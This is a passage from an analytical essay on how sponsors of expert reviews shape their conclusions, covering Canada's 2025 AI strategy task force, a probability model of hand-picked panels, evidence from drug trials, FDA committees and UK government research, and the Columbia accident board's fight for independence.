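| Research and talent | Diane Gutiw (CGI Canada) | Gail Murphy (British Columbia), Michael Bowling (Alberta), Arvind Gupta (Toronto) | |
| Adoption | Olivier Blais (Moov.AI), Cari Covent (technology executive), Dan Debow (Build Canada) | | |
| Commercialisation | Louis Têtu (Coveo), Michael Serbinis (League), Adam Keating (CoLab) | | |
| Scaling companies and attracting investment | Patrick Pichette (Inovia Capital), Sonia Sennik (Creative Destruction Lab), Ben Bergen (Council of Canadian Innovators) | Ajay Agrawal (Toronto) | |
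| Safe AI and public trust | Joelle Pineau (Cohere) | Mary Wells (Waterloo), Taylor Owen (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy), Doyin Adeyemi (student, Toronto) | |
| Education and skills | Alex LaPlante (Royal Bank of Canada) | David Naylor (Toronto) | Natiea Vinson (First Nations Technology Council), Sarah Ryan (Canadian Union of Public Employees) |
| Infrastructure | Garth Gibson (VDURA), Ian Rae (Aptum) | | Marc Etienne Ouimette (Digital Moment) |
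| Security | James Neufeld (samdesk) | | Shelly Bruce (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Sam Ramadori (LawZero) |

By this count, 15 of the 28 members came from business, including everyone who worked on adoption and commercialisation. In a Canadian Press story carried by CKOM, the law professor Teresa Scassa called the panel "skewed towards industry voices". She also thought the instruction to consult networks sounded "a lot like insider networking", according to Darpan Magazine. Her second complaint matters more under a short deadline, because members will mostly ask people they already know, who are likely to share their views.

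In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa writes that the panel at first had no Black members and that the government hurriedly added a law student after Black academics protested.

Some members had a direct interest in the advice. Pichette recommended that the government back national champions such as Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models, and his firm is an investor in Cohere, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. But the panel was not uniformly friendly to the company or the government. Patriquin (2025), in *Carney’s haste may make bad AI policy*, quotes an unnamed member who called a deal in which Ottawa gave Cohere $240 million for computing "a dumb, dumb deal". (Sums here are in Canadian dollars.)

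### The questions

ISED put the same 26 questions to the task force and the public, and its *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) lists them all. Most assumed that Canada should use more AI and build a bigger AI industry. One was "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Another was about how government and industry could "accelerate responsible uptake". Only two used the word "risks", and none asked about job losses, the environment or uses of AI that Canada should rule out. The survey also included prompts suggesting what people might write about. One, reproduced in the Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, mentions "breakthroughs and first-mover advantage".

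The questions about safety were more open. One was what "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" Canada needed, and respondents could propose anything from a voluntary code to a strict law. Patriquin thought the questions showed genuine concern about AI's risks.

People answered in their own words, so they could raise subjects that ISED had left out. Many did, and ISED's summary records widespread worry about lost jobs, environmental damage and overhyped technology. The wording of the questions therefore did not stop people from objecting, but it meant that nobody had to respond to the objections. On average, each person answered fewer than six of the 26 questions.

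### What fits into thirty days

Patriquin reports that the government wanted a five-to-seven-page memorandum from each member. In a month, an expert can write one by restating her earlier proposals, asking colleagues for theirs and citing published research, but she cannot run a survey, obtain records from government departments or find out whether an existing programme works.

Where evidence was missing, several members recommended collecting it later. Adeyemi wanted an audit of how federal departments use AI, and Gupta wanted a review of research funding programmes. Naylor proposed a temporary group to study other countries' plans for AI adoption and write a better one for Canada. The task force might have done this itself with more time.

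If a deadline is too short for anyone to gather new evidence, the sponsor's starting assumption is likely to survive. In Canada, the assumption was that faster AI adoption would benefit the country. More time can change findings, as it did when OpenAI gave its outside investigators six days instead of two. A short deadline does not in itself favour optimists, since claims that AI will create jobs need evidence as much as claims that it will destroy them. Critics could also write quickly by using published work, which supplied most of the ten kinds of harm listed in the open letter that attacked the consultation.

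The public's answers had the same limits. Scassa argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and are hardest on civil society groups, small businesses and individuals with full workloads. Those who already had material could still meet the deadline. Sheshjavani's *Help define the next chapter of Canada’s AI Leadership* drew on two years of research and roundtables about AI and the arts. CCIA (2025), a Washington trade association for technology companies, also replied within the month.

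It is harder to show how many people the deadline kept out. More than 11,300 people took part in what ISED called the largest public consultation in its history, and 83 per cent of them answered as individuals. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* gives the technology sector's share as 35 per cent but omits that only 1,860 people named a sector, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest.

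Task force members had more time in practice than the public did. Their reports were due in November, but *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (Owen, 2026) is dated 22 January. Scassa notes that the public received no extension. Some members sent more than one report, and the 32 reports averaged about 11 pages.

### The case for speed, and the objections

Solomon argued that a 30-day process would avoid outdated policy. "We can't talk ourselves to death on this," he said, according to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force*. He blamed "committee-itis" for delays in government. He also considered the panel balanced. His worry about delay was reasonable, because a two-year inquiry into AI may end up describing systems that few people still use.

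Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of 2025, "almost two years ahead of schedule", according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025). It came out instead on 4 June 2026, more than eight months after the launch. The public had one of those months to comment, and the government used most of the others to analyse the advice and write the strategy.

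More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, demanding that the government extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey, whose language they considered leading. The signatories called the consultation a "facade" for an agenda already decided and said they would not take part. The government could have granted the extension with little difficulty, because the strategy did not appear until four months after the date they proposed.

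Other critics stayed involved. The digital rights group OpenMedia signed the letter but also made a submission. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2025) complained to Solomon that the panel favoured "commercial or institutional interests", although the union's own researcher, Ryan, sat on it. *Canada's Next Chapter in AI*, a milder letter, praised the government's decisive start and asked for more inclusion.

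In January 2026 some of the signatories opened a "People's Consultation on AI". They sent the government 65 submissions on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. The official survey drew far more responses, 11,300, but a survey takes less work to answer, and some of the 65 submissions came from organisations. The boycott probably made the official results somewhat less critical.

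### How ISED summarised the answers

ISED sorted the 64,600 survey answers with survey software and four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It processed the task force's reports in the same way. Staff reviewed the output at several stages, and ISED said the system put answers in the right category at least 90 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 6,500 answers would have been put in the wrong category. Some of the text in the published summary came directly from the models.

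In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost objected that ISED had not disclosed its prompts or how the reviewers checked the results. Readers also could not tell how many people held each opinion. When a summary includes demands for both strict rules and fewer rules but doesn't give numbers for either, officials can choose which demand to follow.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) tested the summary by having two other AI systems summarise the members' reports. He concluded that ISED had softened the experts' warnings and hidden their disagreements, especially about regulation. His test also relied on AI, but a BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages, and the resulting digest shows a clear split. Debow wanted AI rules kept "clear and lightweight" and opposed reviving AIDA, an AI bill that had failed in Parliament. Wells wanted an independent regulator and "red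 lines" for the most dangerous uses. ISED reported "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulatory frameworks, a phrase both could accept while disagreeing about the law.

Either the models or the officials who edited their output may have caused this. Scassa points out that people spin summaries too. She also gives ISED credit for publishing the members' reports and the survey data, which Geist needed for his comparison. ISED controlled the summary, but it let readers check it against the originals. Geist had doubted the panel when Solomon appointed it, but after reading its work he thought the members had given candid advice.

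### What reached the strategy

Many of the members' proposals have some counterpart in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The table compares proposals from BetaKit's digest with the strategy. Information on the growth fund's size and the German partnership comes from VIATEC, a technology association.

| Members' proposals | Strategy of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agrawal: five "moonshot" projects; Covent: missions in strategic sectors | An AI Missions Program, starting with $200 million for health |
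| Gutiw: a national effort on AI literacy | Free entry-level training for all Canadians |
| Ramadori: a coalition of middle powers | An alliance launched with Germany |
| Serbinis: three investment funds worth $9 billion | A $500 million growth fund |
| Owen: online safety and privacy laws that cover AI, and a digital safety commission | Promises of both laws; the chapter on protecting Canadians does not mention a commission |
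| Wells: an independent regulator and red lines | Neither appears in the chapter on protecting Canadians |

These similarities do not prove that the task force influenced the strategy. When ISED opened the consultation, it was already asking how to speed up adoption, scale Canadian companies, strengthen domestic infrastructure and build trust, and all of these became major parts of the strategy. One member had told Patriquin that the plan might be what Patriquin called "effectively pre-baked". The government could probably have written much of the strategy without the task force, though perhaps with fewer specific programmes.

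The government's position on regulation ended up closer to Debow's than to Wells's. Geist (2026) reports in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government has no plans for AI-specific regulation. It promised a certification programme for trustworthy products and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models. Survey respondents had asked for more, including strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for companies that broke the rules. ISED had described a general consensus around transparency, standards, audits and AI literacy in its conclusions. Scassa called this "a rather convenient consensus" because it matched where she thought the government was already heading.

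The strategy differs most from the public's answers on pace. According to ISED's summary, respondents urged caution, whereas the strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. In his foreword, Solomon called the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach" that Canadians had asked for, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase in eight years. The government was entitled to disagree with the respondents, who chose to take part and were not a representative sample. CUPE thought the strategy offered workers too little protection, according to Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy*.

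In *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, Baxter (2026) found the strategy light on timelines and details. The sprint explains at most part of this, since officials had seven months after the survey closed to work them out.

### Adversarial review of a national strategy

The task force was not a red team, because its members gave their advice before there was a draft strategy to attack. ISED's summary describes no later stage at which critics would examine one. Some survey respondents proposed red team exercises, but for Canada's security. The US commission was not a formal adversarial review either, because Congress had asked it how to advance AI. These two cases cannot show whether any other government has commissioned such a review of its AI strategy, or on what terms.

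The government had time for a red team between February and June 2026. It could have given a draft to people who had not written it, including some who doubted that faster adoption was wise, and asked them how the plan might fail. It could then have published their report alongside the strategy, as it had published the task force members' reports.

A later ISED consultation on AI transparency, which closed on 23 September 2026, was more open in one respect. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, ISED issued a discussion paper and asked whether further intervention was needed at all. In its 2025 survey, ISED had asked how to speed up adoption without first asking whether Canada should.

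## How far a sponsor's choices move a verdict

Team B's minutes and the Climate Working Group's emails show that each panel's members held predictable views, but a single case cannot show how much the choice of members affected the verdict. A simple calculation gives an idea of how large the effect can be, and researchers have measured parts of it in drug trials, drug advisory committees and government-funded research. Their evidence is strongest on control over releasing the findings, weaker on the choice of question and members, and weakest on time and access.

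### A panel of five

Suppose a ministry asks five experts to review a plan. Suppose also that 70 per cent of all qualified experts would object to the plan if it were unsound, and 30 per cent would mistakenly object if it were sound. The five judge the plan independently, and the panel objects if at least three of them do.

If the ministry draws the members at random, the chance that exactly three object to an unsound plan is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, since there are ten ways to pick three people from five. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and the chance of all five is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the panel objects to an unsound plan 84 per cent of the time. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 gives a 16 per cent chance that it objects to a sound plan.

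The panel therefore approves 84 per cent of sound plans and 16 per cent of unsound ones, so it is about five times as likely to approve a sound plan as an unsound one. A reader who thought the plan equally likely to be sound or unsound should, after the panel approves it, be about 84 per cent confident that it is sound.

Now suppose the ministry wants approval. It reads each candidate's earlier work to guess whether that person will support the plan, and appoints only those it expects to. Its guesses are right 80 per cent of the time, for objectors and supporters alike. If the plan is unsound, 14 per cent of all candidates are objectors whom the ministry mistakes for supporters (0.7 × 0.2), and 24 per cent are supporters whom it identifies correctly (0.3 × 0.8). Objectors are then 14 out of every 38 candidates it expects to support the plan, or 37 per cent. If the plan is sound, they are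 6 out of every 62, or just under 10 per cent.

Putting these shares into the majority calculation gives the last row of the table. In the middle row, the ministry picks three members and somebody else draws the other two at random.

| How the panel is chosen | Objects to an unsound plan | Objects to a sound plan | Approval favours "sound" by | Objection favours "unsound" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
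| All five at random | 84% | 16% | 5.1 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| Ministry picks three | 50% | 3.5% | 1.9 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| Ministry picks all five | 26% | 0.8% | 1.35 to 1 | 34 to 1 |

Approval from the hand-picked panel should raise an undecided reader's confidence in the plan from 50 to only 57 per cent, even though every member was honest and the ministry misjudged one candidate in five. An objection from the same panel is rare, but it is very strong evidence against the plan because the ministry chose members it expected to approve.

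A larger panel makes the problem worse. With eleven members, a random panel is about 12 times as likely to approve a sound plan as an unsound one, but a hand-picked panel is only 1.2 times as likely. Fewer than half of the hand-picked members object even when the plan is unsound, so adding members makes a majority of objectors less likely. The result also depends heavily on how well the ministry guesses. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, its five-member panel would object to only 6 per cent of unsound plans.

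### When members persuade one another

Members of real panels discuss the plan before they vote, and the effect depends on what persuades them. If everyone defers to a forceful chair, the panel's verdict is no better evidence than one person's opinion. Approval from a random panel then favours "sound" by only 2.3 to 1. For a hand-picked panel the figure is 1.4 to 1, slightly higher than without this deference, because the other members can no longer outvote a chair who objects. If instead the minority always adopts the majority's view, the verdict stays the same but the vote becomes unanimous, so the panel looks more certain than its members were before the discussion.

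Discussion helps most when somebody can prove that the plan has a flaw, such as an arithmetic error, because one member who spots it can show the others. Even the hand-picked panel has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one objector to an unsound plan (1 − 0.63⁵), so the ministry's choice of members would then matter much less. But such proof is seldom available for questions like Team B's about Soviet intentions, and a lone objector without it may give up.

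### Companies that leave before publication

Control over release can mislead readers even if every review is accurate. Suppose ten companies agree to an outside review and three of them have serious problems. Two of those three read their draft reports and withdraw under a right of silent exit. The published report covers eight companies, one of which has serious problems, so readers see a rate of one in eight when the true rate is three in ten.

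If the report disclosed that two unnamed companies had left, readers could work out that between one and three of the ten had serious problems, and that the published rate of one in eight might be too low. If the companies left for reasons unrelated to their results, the published rate would be right on average. METR accepted a silent-exit term in its 2026 review of four AI companies, though there is no sign that any company used it.

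### Drug trials and who pays for them

In medicine, researchers can compare hundreds of studies that had different funders. The company that makes a drug often pays for the trial, helps design it and influences whether the results are published. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It was written for Cochrane, an organisation that assembles medical evidence.

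Industry-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, one would expect about 64 out of 100 industry-funded studies to report favourable results and about 67 to reach favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Their search ended in 2015.

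The industry-funded studies looked no worse on most standard checks of method, and they did better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, and a reader who checked only the methods would probably have missed this.

A newer analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, also found that trials funded only by industry favoured the company's product more often, in 92 per cent of cases compared with 80 per cent for trials with mixed funding. Doctors may cite successful trials more, so these percentages are probably higher among heavily cited trials than among trials in general.

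### Whether sponsors simply back winners

These comparisons have an innocent explanation. Companies spend money on drugs they have reason to think will work, just as a minister may commission a review of a programme that is already going well. Their studies would be favourable more often even if the funder had no influence on the findings.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same two drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for fourteen trials against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

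Oostrom applied this method to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The innocent explanation was partly right, because companies did test more effective drugs, though they also chose weaker comparison drugs. But even when the same two drugs were compared, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective if its maker or marketer was involved in the trial. That is about half the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest treatment in its trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations.

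She then looked for the cause. Observable differences in dosage, length of trial and type of patient explained only about 4 per cent of the effect, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the true share could be 45 per cent. She could not observe some other features of the trials, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

Selective publication seems to explain much more. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials and found that a good result made publication more likely mainly for drugs whose makers were involved in the trial. She also checked 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and had results for only 23 per cent of them. She estimated that including the missing trials would remove between about half and 90 per cent of the funding effect, depending on how many there are. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and it assumes that the missing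 trials resemble the unpublished ones she found.

This is the silent-exit problem on a much larger scale. The funding effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Registration reveals that a trial exists, so outsiders can ask what happened to it. Other openness rules and changes in publishing habits came around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

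### Financial ties and committee votes

The best figures on membership come from studies of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. The FDA appoints these experts itself, so the studies show how members with ties to a drug company vote, but not the full effect of letting the company choose the whole committee.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company whose product was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. If members without ties split evenly, those with ties only to that company would have a 60 per cent chance of voting in its favour. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote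 detectably differently from members with none.

The effect was much larger for members who had served on advisory boards for that company alone. Their odds of voting for it were almost five times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 83 per cent. The researcher (now Genevieve Kanter) gave similar figures at a conference covered by AJMC, a health-care publication. She reported an increase of about ten percentage points for financial ties in general, and a rise from 50 to 85 per cent for advisory roles or an ownership stake.

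These ties were not randomly assigned, and a company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, in which case the payment did not change their minds. That possibility matters a great deal when judging whether payments corrupt people, but less to a sponsor choosing a panel, who only needs to predict the votes. If candidates were evenly divided and the ministry guessed their views with 80 per cent accuracy, each member it chose would have an 80 per cent chance of being favourable. Going by Pham-Kanter's figures, a past seat on the company's advisory board predicts a member's vote about as well.

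Committee decisions seem to have changed much less than individual votes. The Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* describes a study of 221 meetings in which excluding the members with ties would not have changed any final result. Most of the ties were modest, and 80 per cent of the consulting agreements were worth $10,000 or less. A few predictable members should also have little effect. In the five-member example, a single vote decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens about 26 per cent of the time on a random panel. Making one member ten percentage points more likely to vote a given way would therefore change fewer than three results in a hundred, though a sponsor who fills most of the seats has far more influence.

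Later research has not settled how much members' ties matter. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and found mixed evidence on whether members' ties were linked to their votes. The pattern was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, whose odds of giving favourable testimony were three to six times as high if they had financial ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied how common such ties were among the committees' lay members, but not how those members voted.

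The evidence is similarly uncertain for panels that write treatment guidelines for doctors. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to make favourable recommendations. The confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect.

Ties can also be a sign of expertise, since companies want advice from people who know the field. According to the trade blog Policy & Medicine, James Cooper and Joseph Golec found that committees with conflicted members agreed more often with the FDA's final decisions and with stock market predictions. But agreement with the FDA is a weak test of who was right, because the agency usually follows its committees. Another speaker at the conference covered by AJMC said the FDA's actions matched its committees' advice 86 per cent of the time.

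### Who writes the questions

The most direct evidence on control of the research questions comes from *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014), a survey of British academics by staff and students at the London School of Economics. The group sent a questionnaire to 357 academics, most of whom had written research reports for the UK government since 2005, and 204 replied. The group asked who had set the research questions and whether the final report supported the government's policy.

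When the researchers set the questions themselves, 23 per cent of 43 reports were supportive, compared with 50 per cent of 80 reports when the government set them and 57 per cent of 44 when the two sides wrote them together. The gap between the last two figures is too small to mean much with so few reports, but the share was clearly higher under joint drafting than when researchers worked alone. The link between leaving the questions to researchers and fewer supportive reports was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

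One respondent said officials wanted a report showing that a programme was cost-effective, and "we had to try to show it in a good light". Another said officials had replaced the whole sample of case studies, which made it more likely to include people who sympathised with the policy. A third was not allowed to compare a government scheme with a realistic alternative, and thought the answer was not worth having.

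The innocent explanation applies here as well. Officials may write precise questions for familiar programmes that are running smoothly, and leave researchers to define the problem when things are going badly. LSE GV314 Group and Page could not test this because they had promised anonymity, which prevented them from examining the subject of each report. They also had no equivalent of Oostrom's matched pairs of drugs, so the difference between 23 and 50 per cent is probably an upper estimate of the wording's own effect.

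Some evidence suggests that departments did not commission research only on safe subjects. Of 215 published reports the group examined, 71 per cent dealt with pilot schemes or policies less than three years old, so the findings reflected on the government's own recent work. Even so, 49 per cent of the academics disagreed that government was often willing to risk research that might expose failings, while 31 per cent agreed.

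The form in which members give their answer can also matter. Sean Tunis has worked with the committee that advises Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. At the conference AJMC covered, he said some experts would criticise the evidence for a drug in private but not in public. The committee eventually changed its voting questions to a rating system, which let members assess the evidence without appearing to make the decision.

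### Pressure on the findings

Sponsors often try to change a report after the researchers have drafted it. In the British survey, 52 per cent of the academics said officials had asked for at least one substantial change to their findings. Most of those asked compromised, 20 per cent simply made the changes, and 5 per cent refused. LSE GV314 Group and Page found no significant link between these requests and how supportive the final reports were. They concluded that the government had the most influence at the beginning, when it set the questions.

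That may understate the effect of editing. Only 15 per cent of reports were supportive where academics simply made the changes officials requested, compared with 46 per cent where officials requested none. Officials probably requested changes mostly to drafts that were already critical. A harsh report can become a mild one and still count as critical in a survey like this. One researcher described officials emailing and phoning every day to have an unflattering analysis removed, and it was eventually cut from the executive summary, the part most readers see.

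The academics were also describing their own conduct. LSE GV314 Group and Page acknowledge that academics had a reason to say they had resisted political pressure, because their reputations depend on resisting it. Researchers at commercial firms, who may depend more on government contracts, did not reply to the group's early approaches and are missing from the survey.

American evaluators report similar pressure. For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) surveyed a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, a body for people who assess programmes and policies. Of the 37 per cent who replied, 42 per cent had at some point felt pressure to misrepresent their findings, usually to make them look better. People who had felt such pressure may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the others had felt it, about 16 per cent of the whole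 sample would have.

*Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compared surveys of evaluators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, evaluators named the person who commissioned the work as the main source of influence. The surveys show that pressure is common and where it comes from, but not how often it succeeds.

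### Time, access and AI reviews

The argument about time and access rests mostly on individual cases. The extra days that OpenAI gave the outside investigators of its Hugging Face incident changed their report, but one investigation cannot show how often more time has that effect. Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2021) list unhelpful timeframes and tight funding among the obstacles when officials commission evaluations, but such a list does not show how much they affect a verdict. In the British survey, 47 per cent of the academics thought that keeping costs down had too much influence on which research was bought, and 23 per cent disagreed. A small budget can rule out a proper comparison group and leave researchers relying on satisfaction surveys, which tend to make a programme look better than it is.

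The statistics on drugs and public policy are only a rough guide to AI. The FDA's committees voted thousands of times on broadly similar questions, but there are still few outside reviews of AI companies, and they differ in subject and terms. The effects could well be larger in AI, because deciding whether a company's models pose a "low" risk relies much more on judgement than assessing a drug trial, which usually has an agreed measure of success.

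## What the cases share and which safeguards have worked

The table shows who held each of the four controls in the seven reviews and how strong the evidence is that the control changed the conclusion. "Strong" means the records show the effect fairly directly, "moderate" means they point to an effect but allow another explanation, "weak" means an effect is plausible but poorly documented, and "none" means there is no sign of one.

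| Review | Question | Members | Time and access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, 1976 | The panel, with Galvin's approval: moderate | Bush, consulting Galvin's committee: strong | Bush and the advisory board: weak | Bush, until the leaks: none |
| Climate Working Group, 2025 | Wright's officials and the authors: weak | Wright: strong | The Energy Department, to suit the EPA: weak | The authors held the text, the department the date: weak |
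| OpenAI's safety committee, 2024 | OpenAI's board: weak | OpenAI's board: weak | OpenAI: none | OpenAI: weak |
| METR's company reviews, 2025–2026 | The companies and METR: weak | The companies, by inviting METR: weak | The companies: weak | The companies, less so over time: moderate, on wording and detail |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | OpenAI, by agreement with the investigators: moderate, on causes only | OpenAI: none | OpenAI: strong | OpenAI, through redaction: weak |
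| US commission on AI, 2018–2021 | Congress: moderate | Fourteen officials: moderate | Congress: none | The commission: none |
| Canada's task force, 2025 | ISED: moderate | The government: weak | The government: weak | ISED: moderate, on the summary only |

These ratings depend partly on which records are public. Much is known about Team B because minutes were declassified, and a lawsuit produced the Climate Working Group's emails. OpenAI's committee has no comparable public record, so its row is the least certain.

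### Attacking a rival's work and reviewing one's own

Sponsors who wanted criticism of someone else's work relied mostly on their choice of members. Galvin let Pipes's panel write much of its own mandate, and Wright's officials let the climate authors keep control of their text. The sponsors could allow this because the members' earlier work made the result fairly predictable.

A company that commissions a review of itself can't easily choose known sympathisers, because customers and regulators would dismiss the result. The reviewers also want to read files that contain real secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic both invited METR, which has criticised the industry, and then negotiated over what METR could see and publish. OpenAI's 2024 committee was an exception, since company staff held most of the seats.

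Congress and ISED each had a policy and wanted help with it. Their questions took the policy as given, so neither review tested the policy itself.

A one-sided panel tends to determine a review's conclusion, and readers can't correct for that because they don't know what the missing members would have found. A narrow scope leaves questions unexamined, but readers who know which ones can allow for that, as they can with the exclusion of training from the Hugging Face investigation. A narrow scope does more harm when the terms are secret, or when somebody cites the review on a subject it never covered, as OpenAI did in its reply to Representative Casar.

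Letting reviewers write their own question does not guarantee their independence. Team B and the Climate Working Group had the most freedom to do this, and both used it to argue for what they already believed. The Hugging Face investigators had much less freedom and still embarrassed their sponsor.

In two of the cases, a court forced a group to obey FACA's openness rules, but the rulings came too late to change much. The space shuttle Columbia investigation is a better test of safeguards because its sponsor gave up control in the first few weeks.

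### The Columbia board, 2003

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. That morning NASA, the US space agency, activated an investigating board under a plan it had adopted after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), six seats went to officers and safety officials from the Air Force, the Navy and the civil transport agencies under the plan. NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, chose the chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, and one member from NASA, Scott Hubbard.

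So O'Keefe had not packed the board, but NASA's charter gave him much control over its work. Sixteen members of the House Science Committee complained to President George W. Bush on 6 February. According to SpaceRef's *Science Democrats Seek Comprehensive and Clearly Independent Accident Review Board*, House Democrats wanted the mandate to cover management and "pressures on the system" as well as the immediate cause. O'Keefe amended the charter the same day.

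Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat on the House space subcommittee, thought the amendment was inadequate. He wrote to Bush again on 7 February, in a letter that SpaceNews (2003) printed, and listed the powers NASA still had. NASA employees would support the board and draft its final report. The board had only 60 days, and it had to follow NASA's policies, coordinate its schedule with O'Keefe, release information under NASA's rules, and report to O'Keefe instead of Bush or Congress.

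On 12 February, members of the House and Senate questioned O'Keefe for four hours at a joint hearing, and AIP reported that the main subject was the board rather than the accident. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, accepted that O'Keefe and Gehman sincerely meant the board to be independent, but said the charter's words "need to match everyone's intent". He also wanted several more members on the board. O'Keefe issued a second amendment that day. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, NASA promised that Gehman would not have to coordinate with the agency or get its approval on any part of the investigation.

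The amended text in SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003) shows that some of the wording changes were small. The NASA team that was originally meant to draft the report would now assist with it "as the Board deems appropriate", and the clauses on scheduling and release use the same phrase. O'Keefe still had to approve the team's members.

On 18 February he signed a full rewrite of the board's rules. According to Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA*, the board no longer had a deadline, would publish its report as soon as it was finished, and had final authority over the NASA staff who helped it. The board's own account adds that it gained its own staff, budget and records. Its chairman could appoint new members, and any member could publish a minority report.

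Gehman used his new position quickly. On 25 February he asked O'Keefe to remove from the investigation the senior managers who had prepared and run Columbia's flight, and O'Keefe reassigned several people. By 5 March five more members had joined, bringing the total to 13. The new members were a retired industrial executive, a former Secretary of the Air Force, a Nobel laureate in physics, the astronaut Sally Ride and John Logsdon, who ran a space policy institute.

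Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the rewrite. The board's report says Gehman and the members proposed it in their first week, while the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed* describes O'Keefe as "bowing to bipartisan congressional pressure". Both could be right, since the members knew which provisions would hinder them and Congress gave O'Keefe a strong reason to agree with them.

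### What the Columbia report could say

The board reported in August 2003, after nearly seven months. It found that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the left wing, which let in superheated air when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. In a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board also called the programme's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

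According to the executive summary, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), NASA had relied on past success instead of proper testing, internal barriers had kept safety information from the people who needed it, and an informal chain of command had grown up outside the agency's own rules. The board also blamed years of tight budgets and the lack of an agreed national vision for human space flight. The White House and Congress share responsibility for both.

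Under NASA's original plan, the board was to identify the "actual or probable causes" of an accident, so determined members could have criticised management without any change to the charter. But a sixty-day deadline would have left them with much less evidence. It would have fallen in early April, before half of the board's ten public hearings, including those on compromises in the shuttle's original design, how complex organisations manage risk, and NASA's budget history. The debris search did not finish until early May.

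The new members also mattered. Logsdon, Ride and Hubbard formed the group that studied NASA's history, budget and culture. Without the new members, only Hubbard, the director of a NASA research centre, would have been on the board of the three. NASA employees would then have drafted any conclusions the board reached.

This is fairly good evidence that the changes widened the report, though it is only one case and the conditions were unusually favourable. Seven people had died in public. SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter* (2003) notes that the shuttles were grounded while the board worked, so O'Keefe needed a report that Congress would believe before he could fly them again. Congress also had a stake in the review, and its oversight committees asked the board to examine the whole shuttle programme from its beginning, partly to inform a debate about the programme's future.

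The board also never became fully independent of NASA. About 400 NASA engineers supported its work, and NASA administered the money that paid several members. To compensate, a team under a Navy engineer told members which NASA analyses needed independent verification and ran separate tests where necessary. When the board realised that NASA owned the database holding its files, it had the Justice Department set up another one.

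### What each safeguard costs

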